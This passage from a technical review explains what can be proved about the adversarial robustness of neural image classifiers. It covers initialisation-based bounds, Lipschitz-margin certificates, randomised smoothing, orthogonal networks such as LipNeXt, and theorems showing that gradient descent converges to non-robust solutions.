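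There is also a theoretical reason to expect the margin to grow slowly. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so Melamed and colleagues argue that training for a number of steps polynomial in $d$ effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches order $(\ln d)^2$. This would change the scaling by only a logarithmic factor, but for $d = 3072$, $(\ln d)^2$ is 64, more than the input's norm of 55. The argument therefore supports the exponent for very large $d$ but is of little use for estimating actual distances in ordinary image classifiers. It also does not bound $G$.

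### A bound based on the initial and final weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, follow the weights through training instead of assuming that they stay random. The date is that of a preprint from October 2025, but Ennadir and colleagues first published the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They bound the expected largest change in a network's output under an attack of Euclidean size $\epsilon$. For a network with $T$ layers after $t$ training epochs, the bound is

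$$\gamma = 2^{tT}\,\epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\big(\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\big),$$

where $W_0^{(i)}$ contains the initial weights of layer $i$ and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights to which training converges.

The theorem assumes that the activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, that the loss is $L$-smooth (its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights), and that gradient descent uses a learning rate $\eta \leq 1/L$. Smoothness then limits each update to $\eta L$ times the distance from the final weights. A layer's norm can therefore grow by a factor of at most $1 + \eta L \leq 2$ per step, plus a term for the final weights. Multiplying the layers' norms gives the bound.

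Each layer contributes a factor of $2^t$, which makes the bound useless after a few dozen epochs. At 300 epochs, the number used in the paper's experiments on graphs, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$, and that this smaller factor grows roughly linearly when $\eta$ is small. But the growth is roughly linear only while $t\eta L$ is well below 1. With $\eta L = 0.01$, the factor after 300 epochs is about 20, while the linear approximation gives 4.

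The bound can grow even when the weights do not. If a network starts at its final weights, gradient descent never changes them, yet after ten epochs the bound is 3,072 times too large for each layer. More generally, the theorem assumes that the weights converge, so the true product of norms approaches a fixed value while the bound increases without limit. Anyone with access to the trained network could get a much tighter bound by computing that product directly.

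The proof also has a gap, because it bounds each layer's update by that layer's own distance from its final weights. A layer already at its final weights can still receive an update while other layers are changing. Smoothness bounds the update only by the distance of all the weights together from their final values.

A second result in the same paper reverses the effect of training time. If the loss is also $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, each layer's contribution to the bound becomes

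$$(1-\mu/L)^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|,$$

which shrinks as training continues. The loss of a ReLU network is not strongly convex without weight decay, because scaling one layer up and the next one down leaves the loss unchanged. But the contrast shows that the predicted harm from longer training comes from the assumptions about the loss.

Even a tight bound of this kind would limit the change in the output, not the distance to a different label. Halving the last layer's weights and biases halves $\gamma$ without moving the decision boundary. The bound therefore constrains the gradient after training but does not constrain $M$. It also does not cover networks with batch normalisation. Soleymani and colleagues proved that sensitivity in these networks can grow exponentially with depth even when no weight matrix has a norm above 1.

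The experiments are more informative than the bound. Ennadir and colleagues mostly trained two-layer graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, on the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer. The attacks changed between 10% and 40% of the graph's links. As training continued, accuracy without an attack rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. Larger initial weights made attacks more successful, with gaps of 5% to 15% for some of the larger attacks.

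They also compared several initialisation methods in an ordinary network trained on MNIST. Accuracy without an attack was similar, but at an attack budget of 0.1 the best and worst methods differed by about 60%. This is good evidence that initialisation can affect robustness after training, but it does not support the factor $2^t$. The experiment would give the same result if larger initial weights survived in directions that training does not use, as Melamed and colleagues describe. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that stopping early reduced vulnerability in their convolutional networks, which independently supports the decline under attack with longer training.

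Ennadir and colleagues present their analysis as the first theoretical study of how initialisation affects robustness, but at least two earlier papers addressed the question, one by Melamed and colleagues (2023) and one by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022). The 2022 paper, *Robustness in deep learning*, studied average robustness in both lazy and non-lazy training and found that the effect of depth depends closely on the initialisation. Measuring margins and input gradients in the MNIST networks would show whether the choice of initial weights changed $M$, $G$ or both.

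## What can be proved about a network after training?

After training, the weights are fixed, so a robustness guarantee can use them directly instead of assuming that they are random. Such a guarantee, called a certificate, gives a radius around one input within which a particular network's prediction cannot change. Other work keeps the generality of the random-weight theorems by characterising the solutions that gradient descent reaches and proving whether they are robust. Certificates apply to real networks, but the certified radius is usually tiny unless the training was designed to enlarge it. The theorems about gradient descent cover only networks with one hidden layer and highly idealised data.

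### Deriving a certificate from the margin

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a certificate from the margin and an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector. If the input moves a distance $\varepsilon$, the logit vector moves at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose the correct logit falls by $a$ and a rival logit rises by $b$. Then $a^2 + b^2 \leq L^2\varepsilon^2$, and the total loss of margin, $a + b$, is largest when the two are equal. It is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The prediction cannot change within the radius

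$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

The proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained, and the result holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Rescaling the logits changes neither the radius nor the true distance.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

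As a small example, take a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits. Its weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, the logits are 8 and 4, so the margin is 4. Both matrices have spectral norm 4, and multiplying these norms gives $L = 16$ and a radius of 0.18. But the first layer stretches one coordinate and the second layer stretches the other, so the network's exact Lipschitz constant is only 4. That value gives a radius of 0.71, which is the true distance to the nearest boundary point, $(1.5, 1.5)$.

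Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a variant that treats the last layer separately. It replaces $\sqrt{2}\,\|W_2\|_2$ with the length of the difference between the two rows of $W_2$ that produce the competing logits. Here that lowers the factor from 5.7 to 4.1 and raises the certified radius from 0.18 to 0.24.

### Why the product of spectral norms certifies so little

The product is accurate only if successive layers align. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the resulting inaccuracy in a small convolutional network on MNIST. They compared the certified radius with the size of the perturbations DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction, and split the gap into three factors. The last column describes a network trained with their own method, which the next subsection explains.

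| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From the product to the largest gradient found anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From there to the largest gradient found near the image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From there to the attack that succeeded | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the factors multiply to 82, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the median certified radius, 0.012, and the median size of a successful attack, 0.97. The factors are estimates, because the largest gradient found is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In ResNet-50, where the product was already about $10^{27}$ before training, a margin of 10 would certify a radius below $10^{-26}$.

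Semidefinite programming gives a tighter bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, write out the program for one hidden layer and one output. Suppose the network's input changes by $\Delta$. Let $p_j$ be the resulting change in the input to hidden unit $j$, and $z_j$ the change in its output. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so $z_j(p_j - z_j) \geq 0$. With output weights $\alpha_j$, the program looks for the smallest $\rho$ and some non-negative multipliers $\lambda_j$ such that

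$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big)^2 + 2\sum_j \lambda_j z_j(p_j - z_j) \;\leq\; \rho\,\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

for all values of $\Delta$ and $z$. The second sum is never negative for a real change in the input, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt{\rho}\,\|\Delta\|_2$.

For the function $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, the product of the two layers' norms is $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the inequality is $\Delta^2 - (\Delta - z_1 + z_2)^2$, which is at most $\Delta^2$, so the program gives the exact constant, 1. In general, the program gives only an upper bound, because it allows combinations of ReLU slopes that no pair of inputs can produce.

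The method is hard to scale because its constraint involves a square matrix with a row for every input and every hidden unit. The first layer of ResNet-50 has about 800,000 units, so a matrix covering that layer alone would have more than 600 billion entries. Later versions of the method scale better, but large image classifiers are still difficult to handle.

A local bound uses only the steepest slope near the image. In the MNIST network, the estimated gain from a local constant was only 13% beyond that from an exact global one. Computing a local constant exactly takes a lot of computation, and sampling gradients near the image cannot certify a bound because the samples can miss the steepest point. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalised steep slopes between training inputs and noisy copies of them. Their best MNIST model kept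 about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced the unconstrained models' accuracy to almost zero, but they describe this robustness as empirical because sampling can miss the steepest slopes.

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's Lipschitz constant altogether. It adds normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and predicts the class that wins most often. If the two leading classes win with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

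$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64, however large the original network's input gradient is. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network. It also holds only with high probability, since the probabilities come from samples, and each prediction requires many passes through the network.

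### Training for a larger certificate

Engineers can train the network so that a quickly computed estimate of its Lipschitz constant is accurate enough, instead of computing a more accurate one. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius and $L$ is the estimated Lipschitz constant. The correct logit must exceed every other logit by at least $\sqrt{2}cL$ for the training example to count as correct. Training can achieve this only by raising the margin relative to $L$. Estimating $L$ at each step takes about as much computation as adding one example to the batch.

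On MNIST, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new guaranteed radius was slightly larger than the size of the attack that fooled the ordinary network on a typical image.

Limiting only the weight matrices protected the network much less than Lipschitz-margin training did. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN in several ways and attacked it with changes of size 0.5. Accuracy under attack was 21.0% with weight decay, 20.4% with a penalty on spectral norms and 55.1% with Lipschitz-margin training. Accuracy without an attack was 98.3% with weight decay and 96.4% with Lipschitz-margin training. The researchers point out that their method enlarges the margins and includes batch normalisation in $L$, whereas normalisation layers can cancel a limit on the weights alone.

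A stricter approach fixes the constant in advance. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, all its singular values are 1, so the product of the spectral norms is also 1. No layer shrinks a signal either, which removes much of the looseness in the bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of imposing the constraint. A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ pulls each matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A parametrisation such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ gives an orthogonal matrix for any square matrix $\theta$. An optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal at every step by moving only within the set of orthogonal matrices.

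A ReLU activation discards the signal wherever it is inactive, so the length of a constrained network's gradient can fall far below 1, and the certificate then underestimates the true distance. Many designs instead use activations that sort groups of values or take absolute values, which preserves the gradient's length.

A small Lipschitz constant is of little use without a sufficient margin, so these networks also need a loss that rewards larger margins. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network of Lipschitz constant 1 on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. The constrained network's margin was only 0.34, but this certified a radius of about 0.24, so the image was at least three times as far from that network's decision boundary as from the ResNet's.

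### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with up to two billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, and their layers shift features between neighbouring image positions instead of using ordinary convolutions. They prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign.

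The table gives percentages of test images. Radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The radius 36/255 is about 0.14, and 108/255 is about 0.42. BRONet is an earlier network from 2025.

| Dataset and network | Correct without an attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
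| CIFAR-10 with generated images, LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images, LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

The drop in accuracy is modest on CIFAR-10 but large on ImageNet, where the ordinary Swin Transformer discussed earlier reached 84.2%. Accuracy drops further when the guaranteed radius is larger. For a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which classified 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%.

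These radii are small for large images. At 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 0.14 is a root-mean-square change of 0.09 grey levels. DeepFool's median first steps on ordinary ImageNet classifiers are of similar length, between 0.09 and 0.20. For 41% of the images, the certificate proves that no change of 0.14 alters the prediction, but it does not cover changes of several grey levels.

More parameters and training data still raise certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. They know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

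The way software computes a certificate can also make it invalid. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 10%, the product of the norms is about eight times too small, which makes the certified radius about eight times too large. Methods that bound the norm from above avoid this problem. Brau and colleagues report that researchers exploited flaws in a published certifier. It certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

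### Which solutions does gradient descent reach?

A certificate describes one finished network but does not explain why ordinary training produces fragile ones. For that, theorists use the result of Lyu and Li on homogeneous networks. Once gradient flow fits the training data under the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for

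$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every training example}.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a point that satisfies them is called a KKT point. The limiting direction determines every adversarial distance, because changing the length of $\theta$ only rescales the output.

A KKT point is not always the smallest solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives simple settings in which gradient flow does not maximise the margin even locally. A theorem about all KKT points still applies, whichever one training reaches.

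Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove such a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs with biases. Their simplest case has $d$ perpendicular inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$, half with each label. They compare two networks with one hidden unit per input, where unit $j$ has output weight $y_j$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
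| Weights of unit $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Margin at every training example | 1 | 1 |
| Change needed to flip a label | at least $\sqrt{d}/2$ | at most $2\sqrt{2}$ |

With 3,072 inputs, the distances are at least 28 for network A and at most 2.8 for network B, even though B has smaller weights. In network A, each example activates one unit and lies far from the thresholds of the others. In network B, each example lies exactly on the thresholds of the others, so a small step towards the examples with the opposite label switches on half the units at once, and their small contributions add up.

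The gradient at a training example does not reveal this fragility. While the other units are off, its length is 0.018 in network B, the fragile one, and 0.036 in network A. Once the opposing units in network B switch on, its gradient length jumps to about 0.71, roughly 39 times as large.

### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

The general theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns $m$ training inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$, with each label making up at least a fixed fraction of the data. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs, it requires

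$$m \leq \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

At every KKT point, a step along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with the appropriate sign, then changes the label that the network gives each training example. The step's length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The same step works for every network that training might reach, whatever its width or initial weights. Yet with at least $m$ hidden units, a network exists whose labels change only at distances of order $\sqrt{d}$.

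The proof relies on the form of a KKT point, where each hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i .$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, $\lambda_i \geq 0$, and $s_{ij}$ is the slope of the ReLU at example $i$. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, moving against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises it for every unit with a negative one. The first part of the step brings all the units with negative output weights to their thresholds. The rest makes these units lower the network's output by at least 2, enough to take it from 1 to −1.

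For about $d$ nearly perpendicular examples, the step has constant length, as in the random-weight theorems, but the proof does not assume random weights. However, with 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, the theorem covers at most 1,024 examples if they are exactly perpendicular and only about eight if their directions are random, far fewer than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A corollary allows any number of examples, as long as those with the smallest margin satisfy the condition, but it proves vulnerability only for those examples.

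Experiments suggest that the conclusion also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and moving them along a single direction changed all of their predicted labels at distances well below $\sqrt{d}$. These distances were almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000. But the networks were trained until the exponential loss fell below $10^{-30}$, which requires a typical margin of about 69. Ordinary training stops much earlier, when the weights may still be far from their limiting direction.

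*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples. Its inputs form $k$ normally distributed clusters, each with one label, whose centres have norm $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. The number of training examples only has to exceed $k$ by logarithmic factors and has no upper limit. Networks of any width then converge to solutions that classify new examples well, but a change to the input much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ flips the predicted label. A robust network exists here too, so having enough parameters, as the law of robustness requires, does not mean that training will find a robust solution.

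The constants in this theorem also put images out of reach. For clusters whose standard deviation per coordinate is $\sigma$, Frei and colleagues assume that

$$k\Big(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i \cdot \mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1\Big) \leq \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1}{10},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the cluster centres. If $\sigma = 1$, even two clusters with perpendicular centres require about 1.4 million input dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018, the condition allows nine clusters, but every example is then almost a copy of its cluster centre.

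### When does the bias favour robustness?

The trained network's robustness depends on whether its hidden units respond to single clusters or to averages of many. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Averaging*, studied gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network, using data with two labels and several clusters whose centres are perpendicular. They proved that each hidden unit learns an average of cluster centres, which makes the network vulnerable to an attack along the averaged direction.

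Pointing one unit at the average of several cluster centres can achieve the same margin with smaller weights than using a separate unit for each cluster. Suppose that $q$ clusters share a label, and that a unit pointing at one centre gives that cluster a margin of 1 when the product of its input and output weight norms is 1. Separate units for all the clusters then need a total of $q$. A single unit pointing at the average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{q}$ with each centre, so it needs a product of $\sqrt{q}$. For 16 clusters, the total is 4 with the single unit and 16 with separate units.

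A different activation function can reverse this. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, considered clustered data like those of Frei and colleagues but raised the ReLU's output to a power, with a suitable normalisation. They found that gradient flow then produces an accurate and robust network. With a third power, the averaged unit's response shrinks by a factor of $q^{3/2}$. For 16 clusters, the averaged unit now needs a weight of 64 to compensate, while separate units still need a total weight of 16.

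The third power also weakens the attack that defeats network B. With ordinary ReLUs, an attacker who moves towards all $q$ opposing centres equally must move a distance of $\sqrt{d/q}$ to cancel an output of 1. The third power makes small responses negligible, which increases this distance to $\sqrt{d}\,q^{1/6}$. Moving towards a single opposing centre is then the better attack, with a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$.

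More detailed labels can also improve robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that a network trained to identify individual clusters learns the separate features, and that these features give a two-class classifier with optimal robustness in their setting. This suggests that robustness could improve if training labels distinguished breeds of dog, not just dogs from cats, but real classes rarely consist of perpendicular clusters.

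### Gradients left over from initialisation

Vardi and colleagues' attack direction is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace that the data span. The vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues identified lies outside that subspace, where training leaves the initial weights unchanged. The table compares the assumptions.

| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues | Melamed and colleagues |
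|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Few, nearly perpendicular inputs | Few clusters with nearly perpendicular centres | Inputs in a linear subspace |
| Width | Any | Any | Any for the gradient bound; very narrow for the proof of an adversarial example |
| Loss | Logistic or exponential | Logistic or exponential | Any |
| Training | Gradient flow, in the limit of infinite time | Gradient flow, in the limit of infinite time | Gradient descent without weight decay; output weights fixed |
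| Vulnerable inputs | Training examples | New examples | Inputs in the subspace |

The two kinds of result are consistent. At a KKT point, every hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the limiting network has no gradient outside the data subspace. The leftover gradient outside that subspace affects robustness only because training stops after a finite time.

Longer training would remove this vulnerability very slowly. If both layers train, the weights in the data subspace eventually grow as $(\ln t)^{1/2}$ and the margin as $\ln t$. The output weights multiply the leftover part of the first layer, so the gradient outside the subspace also grows as $(\ln t)^{1/2}$. To first order, the distance to the boundary in those directions grows as $(\ln t)^{1/2}$, or only 1.4-fold between $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Smaller initial weights and weight decay work faster,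 but neither removes the vulnerability that Vardi and colleagues describe, which comes from the combinations of training inputs that the network learns.
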